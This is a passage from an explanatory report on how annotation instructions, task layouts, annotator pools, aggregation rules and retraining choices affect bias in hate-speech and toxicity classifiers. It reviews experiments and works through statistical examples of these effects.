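These conditions protect the people in the data, but they could also prevent anyone from later tracing bias to differences between annotator groups. If a developer relies on Article 4a to analyse its annotators' ethnicity, outside researchers can't check the analysis against the original records, and the developer can't repeat it after deleting the data. Before deleting the data, the developer would have to run the comparisons that a later investigator might need and keep results for groups large enough that nobody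 can identify an individual.

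## Effects of instructions, question order and suggested answers

Relabelling old data often changes both the annotators and the instructions, but random assignment can separate their effects. The investigator prepares several versions of the annotation instrument, randomly assigns each annotator one version, and collects labels for the same items under each. The groups then differ only by chance, so a gap between their labels that is too large for chance must come from the instrument. The 2019 experiment in which some crowdworkers were told a tweet's dialect used this method. Each annotator should see only one version, because someone who has seen two can compare them and adjust their answers.

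### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the layout of a task alone can change its labels. They took 3,000 tweets from the Davidson dataset, ignored the old labels and recruited 917 people in the United States through the crowdwork site Prolific. Everyone read the same tutorial, which defined hate speech and offensive language and gave examples of each. Each person then labelled up to 50 tweets in one of five randomly assigned layouts. Every tweet received three labels per layout.

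| Version | Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both options on one screen, select all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

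The largest gaps are too wide to be due to chance. Each version had about 180 annotators, so the difference between 26.8% and 33.5% would fall within two standard errors only if individual annotators' rates had a standard deviation of at least about 32 percentage points. The evidence for smaller gaps is weaker. The researchers report a significant difference in hate speech between versions B and C, but it is only 1.4 percentage points, or about two standard errors even if every label is treated as independent.

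Version A produced the fewest labels of both kinds. It is probably the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Kern and colleagues suggest that some annotators ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing both options together made them think more about the distinction. The tutorial may also have contributed. Although it told annotators that some tweets contain both hate speech and offensive language, it first defined offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", which gave annotators who saw both boxes at once more reason to pick just one.

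In versions D and E, annotators applied each label more often when its question came first for the whole batch. Tiredness or boredom in the second half could explain this, but the experiment did not test that explanation. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that annotators became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they worked through a task.

### What changed in the trained models

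Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, an older language model that researchers often use to classify text, on each version's labels. They trained it ten times per version and tested it on 750 other tweets, using the labels from all five versions. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive labels that a model gets right and the share of negative labels it gets right.

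Balanced accuracy varied modestly with the choice of training labels, from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The models trained on version A did worst on offensive language. The models' predictions also differed, with agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranging from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. For hate speech, the model trained on version E's labels needed more data to reach an acceptable score, but this result comes from a single training run at each data size.

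Models did not do better on test labels collected with the same layout as their training labels. They should have if a layout had given "hate speech" a distinct meaning that a model could learn from the text. The layouts seem mainly to have changed how readily people applied the labels. The layout used for the test labels often mattered more than the one used for the training labels, so a developer who collects test labels in only one layout may mistake an effect of the layout for a property of the model.

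The layouts' effect on the labels of individual tweets is harder to measure. The majority labels for hate speech agreed only moderately between versions (alpha of 0.48 to 0.60), but each majority came from three people, and each version had different annotators. Two groups of three using the same layout would also have disagreed on some tweets, and the experiment did not measure how often.

The researchers also did not test whether any layout made a model harsher towards one group. A rise of 6.7 points in hate speech labels could be spread evenly over all tweets, or it could fall entirely on a dialect that made up a third of them, where the rise would be 20 points. An investigator would have to compare the layouts separately for each dialect to find out.

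### Question order and tweet order

*Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which 1,007 people labelled the same 20 tweets. Annotators who answered the hate speech question first labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech, while those who answered the offensive language question first labelled 39.3%. The figure was 41.3% when both options were on one screen.

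The 7.3-point gap may not be purely an effect of question order, because the two versions also had different rules for showing the second question. Annotators who were asked about hate speech first saw the offensive language question only if they answered "no", while those who were asked about offensive language first saw the hate speech question only if they answered "yes". A tweet that an annotator considered hateful but not offensive could therefore get the hate speech label only if the hate speech question came first. Consistent with this explanation, 82.0% of labels were either hateful or offensive with hate speech first, compared with 73.1% with offensive language first. In the later experiment, where everyone answered both questions, reversing the order of the questions for each tweet changed the hate speech rate by only 1.4 points.

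Preliminary results from the same 20 tweets suggest that neighbouring items also affect labels. Annotators labelled a middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder tweets, but 33% of the time after more hateful ones. If a dataset's items arrive in blocks, say one forum at a time, this effect could make annotators harsher towards the community whose posts follow the mildest block. Shuffling the items separately for each annotator prevents this.

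### Changing the definition

In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) varied the definition rather than the layout. They asked 354 people in the United States to rate news articles for four categories of media bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For each category, participants received a definition based on one of three concepts, either in a short version or in a long one with added explanation and examples. For "linguistic bias", the average rating was 3.77 when the definition concerned biased word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that obscures who did what, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. The length of the definition made much less difference, with averages of 3.50 for long definitions and 3.24 for short ones.

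Wessel and colleagues found significant effects in all four categories, but they treated each participant's six ratings in a category as independent. In the worst case, where all six are alike, the test statistics would be six times too large. After correcting for this, only the result for linguistic bias would still be significant.

Participants' politics and gender attitudes had almost no effect on average, but conservatives and liberals may still have read the articles differently. The articles came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets, so if each side saw more bias in the other side's press, the differences would largely cancel out.

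### Reviewing a machine's suggestions

Annotators who check a model's proposed labels risk anchoring, which means staying too close to an initial suggestion. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this kind of work with 2,784 people, who read tables from company reports and judged whether a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI" was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They randomly varied three features of the task:

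- Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus for accuracy.

Only the requirement to correct rejected suggestions had a clear effect. People who had to supply the right value rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was similar, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. Making disagreement more work can therefore bias annotators towards the machine's answer. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of annotators judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

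Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the annotation rules. Suppose a toxicity model wrongly flags 30% of the harmless comments in one dialect and 10% of other harmless comments, and human reviewers catch 31% of these mistakes in both groups. The error rates would fall to about 21% and 7%, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 14, and the next model trained on these labels would learn the remaining bias. High agreement between reviewers would be weak evidence that the labels are correct, because the reviewers may all have accepted the same wrong suggestion.

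People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. The demographic results were mixed. For example, men were more accurate overall, and Black and White participants accepted more wrong suggestions than Asian American ones. Because everyone saw suggestions, the experiment can't show whether these groups differ in how much they trust a machine or would also have differed when reading the tables unaided. It also can't show how far suggestions pull people away from the answers they would otherwise have given. The figures had right answers, and anchoring may work differently for subjective judgements such as offensiveness.

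### Language models that agree with themselves

A language model does not get bored, and it often gives the same label when asked again. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, show why this consistency can mislead. Seven models labelled the same 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had used, under 12 task designs and with three runs of each. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same. The designs differed in whether a model:

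- answered both questions together (in either order) or separately
- saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six
- had to state its confidence.

Median agreement (kappa) was 0.91 between runs of the same design and 0.76 between runs of different designs. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of that range comes from the choice of model. Averaged over designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%.

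Reiter and colleagues use the term "instrument uncertainty" for variation due to the choice of model and task design. For offensive language, an ordinary margin of error for 3,000 tweets would be about ±1.5 percentage points. Including variation between runs, designs and models widened the margin to ±12.8 points, and the equivalent margin for hate speech was ±17.7 points. Labelling more tweets with the same setup would shrink only the ordinary margin.

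The models were more sensitive to design than people were, but the difference was smaller than it appears in the abstract, which compares the human layouts with all 12 model designs. Half of those designs asked for confidence scores, which no human annotator had to give. Among the other six, which still differed from the human layouts, the spread in label rates was 1.4 times the human spread for offensive language and 1.9 times for hate speech.

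A design's effect on people did not predict its effect on the models. Putting both questions together lowered people's rate of offensive language labels by about 6 points but raised the models' rate by about 3. The models also differed from each other. Batches of six raised the rate of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four. Definitions had similarly large effects in Wessel and colleagues' experiment, where four language models rated the same articles as people. The largest difference in ratings between definitions of linguistic bias was 0.84 points for people and between 1.08 and 1.47 points for the models.

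Asking a model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem, and the request itself raised the rate of offensive language labels by 2.3 points. Reiter and colleagues conclude that stated confidence cannot replace testing several designs, although their figures support its use more than that conclusion suggests. On average, stated confidence differed by only 5 to 6 points from the actual rate of agreement with another design. But this average covers many labels and doesn't identify which ones will change.

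A shift that affects all texts equally may be harmless in a study of bias, since the gap between two dialects stays the same. Reiter and colleagues warn that this no longer holds if a design affects some groups more than others. They did not test for this or train classifiers on the labels. An investigator can check with little effort by running several designs on texts from each dialect and comparing the gaps.

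### When an unclear question looks like a group difference

Two groups of human annotators may read the same question differently. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) draws on work by Aroyo and colleagues to distinguish real differences of opinion from disagreement caused by ambiguous items or instructions. For example, "Is this comment offensive?" can mean "does it offend you?" or "could it offend anyone?" In the 2019 dialect experiment, workers gave tweets in African American English much higher scores when asked whether the tweets could offend anyone than when asked whether the tweets offended them personally.

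Two groups might have nearly identical opinions of the comments but interpret the question differently, with most people in group A taking the personal reading and most in group B the general one. A crossed design, which gives each version of the question to part of each group, would reveal this.

| Share of comments marked offensive | "Is this comment offensive?" | "Could this comment offend anyone?" |
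|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 45% |
| Group B | 44% | 46% |
| Gap | 14 points | 1 point |

Of the 14 points, 13 depend on the question's wording, but an investigator who had only the left-hand column would conclude that group B is more easily offended. A model trained on the labels in that column would still learn different standards from the two groups, so the bias would be real. The remedy would be a clearer question, not a different pool of annotators.

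The mixed-effects model for group differences extends to this design:

ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = α + γGᵢ + λIᵢ + ηGᵢIᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ

Here Gᵢ is 1 for annotators in group B and Iᵢ is 1 for those who received the clearer question. The gap between the groups is γ under the vague question and γ + η under the clearer one, so η measures how much the wording changes the gap. As before, uᵢ accounts for differences between individual annotators and vⱼ for differences between items.

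Estimating η requires more annotators than estimating a single gap. In the earlier example with women and men, about 25 annotators per group were enough to detect an 8-point gap. To detect just as reliably that a new wording removes such a gap, a study needs about 49 annotators in each of the four cells, or nearly 200 in total.

In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) used a larger version of this design. Their annotators decided whether sentences about cloning or the minimum wage contained an argument. The researchers recruited liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men, then randomly gave each person one of four guidelines adapted from earlier projects. The 1,013 annotators labelled about ten sentences each, and each of the 600 sentences received a label from every combination of group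 and guideline.

Under one guideline, annotators were asked to mark any opinionated claim as an argument, whatever its relation to the topic, and the share of sentences they marked did not differ significantly by politics or gender. The other three guidelines required a claim to support or oppose something about the topic, and two of these also required reasons or evidence. Under all three, conservatives and men marked significantly more sentences, and conservative men marked the most. The gaps did not simply grow with the number of requirements, so guideline complexity doesn't explain them.

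This is the most direct evidence that an instruction can determine whether a group difference appears, but it has two weaknesses. The tests treat each person's labels as independent, which makes the smaller differences look more certain than they are. The researchers also didn't test the interaction, η, which they needed to do to establish that the gaps differ between guidelines. Finding a significant gap under only one guideline isn't enough. Even under the guideline with no significant gap in rates, the groups agreed poorly on which sentences were arguments.

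Models trained on the labels showed the same pattern. Jakobsen and colleagues trained BERT on each group's labels for one topic and tested it on the other topic. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how well a model finds arguments while avoiding false alarms. Under the claims-only guideline, scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.72 whichever groups supplied the training and test labels. Under the guideline that added only a link to the topic, models trained on conservative women's labels scored 0.36 to 0.39, while those trained on conservative men's labels scored 0.72 to 0.79. The higher scores don't mean that the men labelled better, because a model that calls every sentence an argument would score 0.79 if 65% of sentences counted as arguments.

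### Who is responsible for "annotator bias"

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues that biases researchers attribute to crowdworkers start in the instructions that dataset creators write. On this view, calling this "annotator bias" blames workers for rules they did not set. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) points out that far fewer studies examine bias from how a task is formulated than bias from the workers.

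The tutorial in Kern and colleagues' experiment supports this argument. One of its examples of offensive language is a cheerful tweet about getting an apartment, which insults nobody but addresses the reader as "bitch". A conscientious worker who followed this example would mark many friendly tweets as offensive, especially in communities where the word is common in friendly talk, regardless of the worker's own attitudes. All five layouts used this tutorial, so the experiment can't show how much the example mattered.

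Group differences also appear when everyone has the same instructions. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) measured how accurately individual annotators labelled positive items and how accurately they labelled negative ones. Both rates differed by gender, age and language in most comparisons. Annotators may still have interpreted the same wording differently, which these results alone can't rule out.

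In Sap and colleagues' survey, conservatives were more lenient on anti-Black posts but stricter on swearing. Differences that change direction with the content are harder to attribute to how annotators understood the word "offensive", because a broader or narrower understanding should have moved both ratings the same way.

Instrument and annotator effects can also occur together. In the experiment with 20 tweets, Beck found that labels depended both on whether the questions appeared on the same screen and on the annotator's first language. The workers are not to blame for either result, since whoever commissions the labels also decides whom to recruit. But if annotator groups still differ when the instructions are clear, rewriting the instructions again is unlikely to remove the difference, and the labels will depend on who is recruited.

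## Effects of who is in the pool and how labels are combined

If groups of annotators read the same texts differently, the combined labels depend on how many people from each group are in the pool and on the rule for combining their answers. Changing either can lead a trained model to make the opposite decision, even when the annotators differ only modestly. If the dataset keeps each annotator's labels, an investigator can estimate both effects by recombining the existing answers with different group proportions or a different rule.

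### How a nine-point difference becomes all or nothing

Suppose members of group A mark a certain type of text as offensive with probability 0.6, and members of group B with probability 0.3. The text might be a friendly insult that is common in one dialect. If the pool is half A and half B, a randomly chosen annotator marks such a text as offensive with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. If the pool is 80% A, the probability rises to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54.

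Now suppose three annotators label each text and the majority decides. If each marks it with probability p, the chance that at least two of them do is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

which is about 0.43 for the balanced pool and 0.56 for the other. A classifier that can't tell these texts apart gives them all the same score, and training moves that score towards the share with an offensive label. If the classifier flags everything that scores above 0.5, the two pools lead to opposite results.

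| Pool | One annotator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A | 45% | 43% | 37% | None |
| 80% A | 54% | 56% | 61% | All |

Most of the jump comes from the threshold. A classifier trained on average labels would give scores of 0.45 and 0.54 for the two pools, and its decisions would still be opposite. The decision changes when the pool is two-thirds A. Real classifiers can tell some of the texts apart, so a change of pool would flip only the decisions on texts with scores near the threshold.

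Majority voting adds to the effect here, and adding annotators from the same pool increases it further, but majority voting doesn't always widen differences. With three annotators, it widens small differences between rates when both are between about 21% and 79%, and narrows them when both are outside that range. For example, rates of 10% and 20% become about 3% and 10%.

The formula assumes that each text gets three annotators drawn independently from a large pool, and that they label independently. If the same three people label every text, the result depends on who they are. Two members of A and one of B would give 50.4% of the texts an offensive label, just enough for the classifier to flag them all. Three people drawn from a balanced pool have a 50% chance of including at least two members of A, so balanced recruitment offers little protection to a team this small.

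Members of a group may also agree on which texts are offensive. Suppose everyone in A marks the same 60% of texts as offensive, and everyone in B marks the same half of those. If three annotators were drawn separately for each text, the majority label would be offensive for 45% of texts with the balanced pool and 57% with the other, so the classifier's decisions wouldn't change.

A majority vote can also magnify a bias that all annotators share. If each annotator marks 55% of comments in one dialect and 45% of other comments, a majority vote among three annotators widens the gap from 10 points to 15, and a vote among eleven widens it to 27. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on this gap that grows with the square root of the number of annotators. They conclude that in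 small crowds, majority voting accumulates bias instead of filtering it out.

Their simulation only weakly supports that conclusion. Half of the items in each group were truly positive and errors were equally likely in both directions, so the expected gap is zero for any odd number of annotators. The researchers also prove that as the crowd grows, the gap approaches the gap in the true labels, provided that accurate annotators sufficiently outweigh inaccurate ones. A larger crowd doesn't help when most annotators misread the same phrase, because adding annotators then makes the wrong label more certain.

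### Recombining the labels of a real dataset

With annotator-level labels and a record of annotators' backgrounds, an investigator can run the same comparison on real data:

1. Recombine the labels with the original rule and check that the result matches the published labels.
2. Weight the annotators to imitate a different pool, and recombine.
3. Return to the original weights and change the rule, for example by requiring two-thirds of the votes instead of half.
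4. Count the items whose label flips in each direction, separately for each dialect or topic.
5. Shuffle the group memberships among the annotators and repeat the reweighting, to see how many items flip by chance.

In a hypothetical example, six members of group A and three members of group B label a comment. Five from A and none from B mark it offensive, so the unweighted share is 5/9, or 56%, and the majority label is "offensive". Weighting each A label by 0.75 and each B label by 1.5 imitates a balanced pool. The share then falls to 3.75/9, or 42%, and the majority label becomes "not offensive".

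The direction of the flips matters as much as their number. If reweighting flips 90 of 1,000 AAE comments from offensive to harmless and 10 the other way, the share labelled offensive falls by 8 points. If it also flips 30 of 1,000 other comments in each direction, the share for those comments doesn't change. The make-up of the pool then accounts for 8 points of the original gap between AAE and other comments.

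Reweighting can't supply missing opinions. If five annotators label each item and 20% of the pool belongs to B, about a third of the items will have no label from B at all. Heavy weights also make the result less certain. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) gives the standard measure of this loss, the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

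If eight labels come from group A and two from group B, weighting the groups equally reduces the effective sample from 10 labels to 6.4 and makes half of the result depend on two people.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) provides public data for such tests, releasing the individual ratings of Civil Comments it collected from one pool of African American annotators and another of LGBTQ annotators.

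*Jury Learning* (2022) tried something close to this test with a model that predicts how individual annotators would rate a comment. It asked content moderators to choose the make-up of a 12-person jury for an online community. The share of non-White members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool, which was 74% White. On average, the juries' predicted verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed about those comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for comments whose verdict stayed the same.

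However, the 13.6% doesn't isolate the effect of the pool, because the standard classifier was also a different kind of model. Even when juries were drawn from the same distribution as the dataset, the jury model had a lower error than the standard classifier (0.27 versus 0.41 points on the toxicity scale), so some verdicts would probably have changed with a 74% White jury too. A cleaner test would compare two juries within the same model and count how many of the comments with changed verdicts contain each group's language.

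*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how well majority labels matched each annotator's own. In a sentiment dataset, average agreement (kappa) was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, with no significant difference by gender or politics. The racial gap is small, and it is less certain than its p-value of 0.03 suggests because the test had about 2,390 observations but the dataset had only 1,481 annotators. Agreement varied much more between individuals. In another dataset, 27 of 82 annotators had agreement below 0.3 with the majority on labels of disgust.

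What the flipped items have in common can help explain a model's behaviour. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted simple rules to the majority label within each demographic group of the DICES chatbot data. One rule for college-educated annotators picked out a conversation in which a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators called it unsafe, perhaps because it resembled medical advice, while annotators with a high school education or less called it safe. Most groups had rules that identified conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The rules can only move a label towards unsafe, so this method can't find content on which a group is more lenient than the majority, which is what an investigator would look for with a reclaimed slur.

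### Matching the pool to a population

Pollsters also work with samples that don't match the population, and they correct for this with weights. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the idea to training labels. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. Its first step, post-stratification, gives each annotator in group s the weight

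w_s = P_s / S_s

where P_s is the group's share of the target population and S_s its share of the annotator pool.

In their example, the population is half A and half B, but two-thirds of the pool is A. The weights are 0.5 ÷ 2/3 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 ÷ 1/3 = 1.5 for B. Only the ratio matters, so the researchers multiply both weights by 4/3 to get 1 and 2, then add one copy of every B label to the training data. Copying labels this way involves rounding the weights to whole numbers, so weights of 0.9 and 1.2 would both round to 1 and change nothing unless the investigator first multiplied them by a larger constant.

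Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on the 3,000 tweets from the earlier experiment that used five task layouts. They took 12 of each tweet's existing labels and calculated p, the share that were "offensive". They then invented two types of annotator. Type A marks the tweet as offensive with probability p − β and type B with probability p + β, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. The bias β ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. The last column below follows from these definitions wherever the limits of 0 and 1 don't apply.

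| Training set | Labels per tweet | Expected share marked offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 A, 6 B | p |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 A, 3 B | p − β/3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 A, 3 B | p − β/2 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 A, 3 B and a copy of each B label | p |

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on each set and measured the average distance between its predicted probability and p. For offensive language, the unbalanced sets produced worse calibration, and the error grew with β. The adjusted set did about as well as the representative one. But F1, their measure of accuracy, was nearly the same for all four sets.

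F1 hardly moved because the yes-or-no answer changes only for tweets that between 50% and 65% of the population finds offensive. With β at 0.30, the larger unbalanced set lowers the expected share of offensive labels by 15 points. For a tweet that 70% of the population finds offensive, the expected share drops to 55%, which is a serious calibration error but leaves the answer unchanged. The researchers also split each dataset into its own training and test parts. If they calculated F1 on those test parts, a model trained on labels from an unbalanced pool was tested against labels from the same pool.

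Two models can have similar accuracy even when they make opposite decisions. In the example with majority votes of three, the classifier trained on the balanced pool flags no texts of this type and matches 57% of that pool's labels, while the one trained on the 80% A pool flags them all and matches 56% of its pool's labels. Developers should therefore check calibration and flag rates for each kind of text, using labels from a pool that represents the stated standard.

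PAIR did not help with hate speech, where only 16.7% of labels were positive. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label and the design of the simulation. Much of the problem seems to be that probabilities can't fall below 0. If 5% of the original annotators called a tweet hateful and β is 0.20, type A's probability of doing so falls only to 0, while type B's rises to 0.25. The expected share of hateful labels is then 12.5% in the representative set and 8.3% in the smaller unbalanced set. The researchers used the original 5% as the correct answer. The unbalanced set is closer to it, so the test favoured the less representative pool.

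Copying labels is also a noisy correction when positive labels are scarce. Three type B annotators, each with a 0.25 probability of saying "yes", would all say "no" 42% of the time, and PAIR would then copy three "no" labels. When the researchers restricted the data to tweets with p between 0.4 and 0.6, where the limits no longer matter, the adjusted and representative sets showed signs of doing better than the unbalanced ones for hate speech too.

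The simulation shows that reweighting can work when group membership is the only cause of the difference and the investigator knows everyone's group. The groups were invented, and the bias shifted every tweet's label by the same amount. The researchers created only one random version of each dataset and did not test whether any model treated groups of speakers unequally.

Weighting real annotators' labels reduces bias only if the characteristics used to set the weights are related to the labels. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias. Weighting toxicity labels by race or gender could fail in the same way if annotators' beliefs about racism affect their labels more.

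An investigator also has to choose the target population that the weights should match. If a country is 80% A, a pool that is 80% A is already representative, so all the weights are 1 and the classifier in the example still flags every text. If the stated standard is the judgement of the dialect's own speakers, the weights should match that community instead.

How much the choice of target population matters depends on the demographic trait. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 chatbots and weighted the results to census data. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Participants chose their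 own topics, so some of the difference may come from what each age group asked. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that when a chatbot is chosen by a single group's ratings, people outside that group tend to get one they like less. Both results concern choices between finished models. Other experiments train chatbots under different rules for combining ratings to test how those rules affect the model itself.

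### What each rule leaves for a later trace

Developers usually choose an aggregation rule for accuracy or convenience, but the choice also determines which of these tests remain possible. The first four rows of this table show the four levels of detail that Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish in published labels.

| What the developer keeps | What a later investigator can do | What is missing |
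|---|---|---|
| One majority label per item | Compare label rates between dialects | The size of the split and who was on each side |
| The average or vote counts | Find disputed items and try other thresholds | Who disagreed, and whether it was always the same people |
| Every label, with a code for each annotator | Apply any rule and measure each annotator's strictness | Differences between demographic groups |
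| Every label, with annotators' backgrounds | Reweight the pool and compare groups | Views of people who were never recruited |
| Only a model of each annotator | Predict how another pool would vote on any text | The labels themselves |

The two datasets behind the 2019 findings on AAE are in the first two rows. Prabhakaran and colleagues list the Founta dataset as an example of the first level and the Davidson dataset as an example of the second. Researchers can therefore try a different threshold on the Davidson labels, but they cannot use either published dataset to estimate how the labels would change with more AAE speakers in the pool.

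Majority voting can also make consistent disagreement look random. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that two sentences with the same phrase can get opposite labels because different annotators saw them. In the example with the balanced pool, 43% of near-identical texts are labelled offensive and 57% are not. This looks like carelessness to an investigator who has only the final labels, even if every annotator was consistent.

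Averaging preserves the size of the split, but unless the dataset also records the number of annotators, an average of 0.4 could mean that two of five people objected or that 400 of 1,000 did. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) gives examples of this imbalance in annotator numbers in toxicity datasets. An average can also differ from the probability that a label is correct. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), by Singer, Arab and colleagues, vote shares understated this probability across 39 datasets, so a label chosen by 70% of annotators tended to match the reference label more than 70% of the time. This matters if each item has one correct answer. If the aim is to record the spread of opinion, the vote share is the right quantity, provided that the pool represents the right people.

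Some developers weight annotators by their estimated reliability. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, so people who often disagree with the emerging consensus lose influence. In the simplest version, an annotator with accuracy a gets a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)). If the method rates members of the majority as 90% accurate and members of a minority as 60% accurate, one majority vote outweighs five minority votes. This is sensible if the minority annotators are careless, but it gives their labels too little weight if they understand the text better than the majority does.

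Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated a pool of annotators split 80 to 20 between two groups. As the groups disagreed on more items, methods that assume a single truth remained accurate about the majority's views but became less accurate about the minority's. NUTMEG instead infers a label for each group while still discounting careless answers, but it needs enough people from each group. Five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority that made up 30% of the pool, but even 15 labels per item gave lower accuracy for one that made up 10%.

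On real data from POPQUORN, NUTMEG's labels led to better predictions of politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness. That fits the reanalysis of the same offensiveness ratings, which found no significant demographic differences after accounting for differences between individual annotators, so there may have been no group difference for the labels to preserve.

Modelling each annotator separately preserves their disagreement until the predictions are combined. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a network with shared layers and a separate output for each annotator, then took a majority vote of the outputs. This model matched or beat one trained on majority labels in seven tasks, and the variation among its outputs matched annotators' actual disagreement better than standard measures of uncertainty did. An investigator could use such a model to predict missing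 labels, such as those group B would have given to the third of items that none of its members saw.

Those predictions are weaker evidence than recorded labels. One of the datasets had 18 annotators with about 4,800 labels each, but many crowdworkers label only a few dozen items, which is too few to learn a person's habits. As a compromise, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree and models each group. This needs no demographic data, but a group may not match any community whose treatment is in question.

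Keeping disagreement in training does not guarantee a better model. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared three models on HateXplain. The model trained on majority labels and the one trained on vote shares both fell from about 80% accuracy on undisputed posts to 58% on disputed ones. The drop was even larger for the third model, which had a separate output for each annotator. Part of the drop is unavoidable if the majority label counts as the correct answer, because other annotators could easily have reversed that label on disputed posts. On the boundary between hateful and offensive posts, the majority-label model was more confident in its errors than the per-annotator model (71% compared with 50%).

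A developer can train on majority labels and still archive the individual ones. For tracing bias later, the archive matters more than the rule used to combine labels for training, because any combined label can be recomputed from the individual labels, but individual labels cannot be recovered from combined ones.

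## Retraining on changed labels and ranking labels by influence

A difference between two sets of labels matters to users only if it changes the model trained on them. After training, a difference can have no effect, or a modest one can lead to opposite decisions. Researchers can test this directly by changing one thing about the labels, retraining the model and comparing the results. When retraining takes too much computation, influence functions can estimate how the model would change if a single training example had a different weight or label.

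### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose a toxicity model flags harmless comments in AAE more often than other harmless comments, and an investigator suspects that too few AAE speakers labelled its training data. A controlled test would work like this:

1. Collect new labels for the same comments from two pools, one that resembles the original pool and one with more AAE speakers. Give both pools the same instructions and collect the same number of labels per comment.
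2. Combine each pool's labels with the same rule.
3. Train the same base model on each set of labels, with the same settings and the same order of examples.
4. Repeat the pair of runs with several random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of examples and the starting values of new parameters.
5. Measure both models' false positive rates for each dialect against reference labels, and compare the gaps.

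The number of labels has to match because a model usually learns more from more labels, whoever supplied them. The last step compares the gaps between the two dialects' rates because milder labels might lower both rates equally.

Here are invented results for five seeds, showing how many percentage points higher the false positive rate is for AAE.

| Seed | Gap with the original kind of pool | Gap with more AAE speakers |
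|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 9 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 17 | 11 |
| Average | 14 | 10 |

The gap falls by 4 points on average, with a standard error of about 0.7. But someone who trained each model only once, with different seeds, might have seen a gap of 11 points with the old labels and 12 with the new ones, and concluded that the new labels made the bias slightly worse. For the same reason, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the order of examples fixed when retraining language models on altered data.

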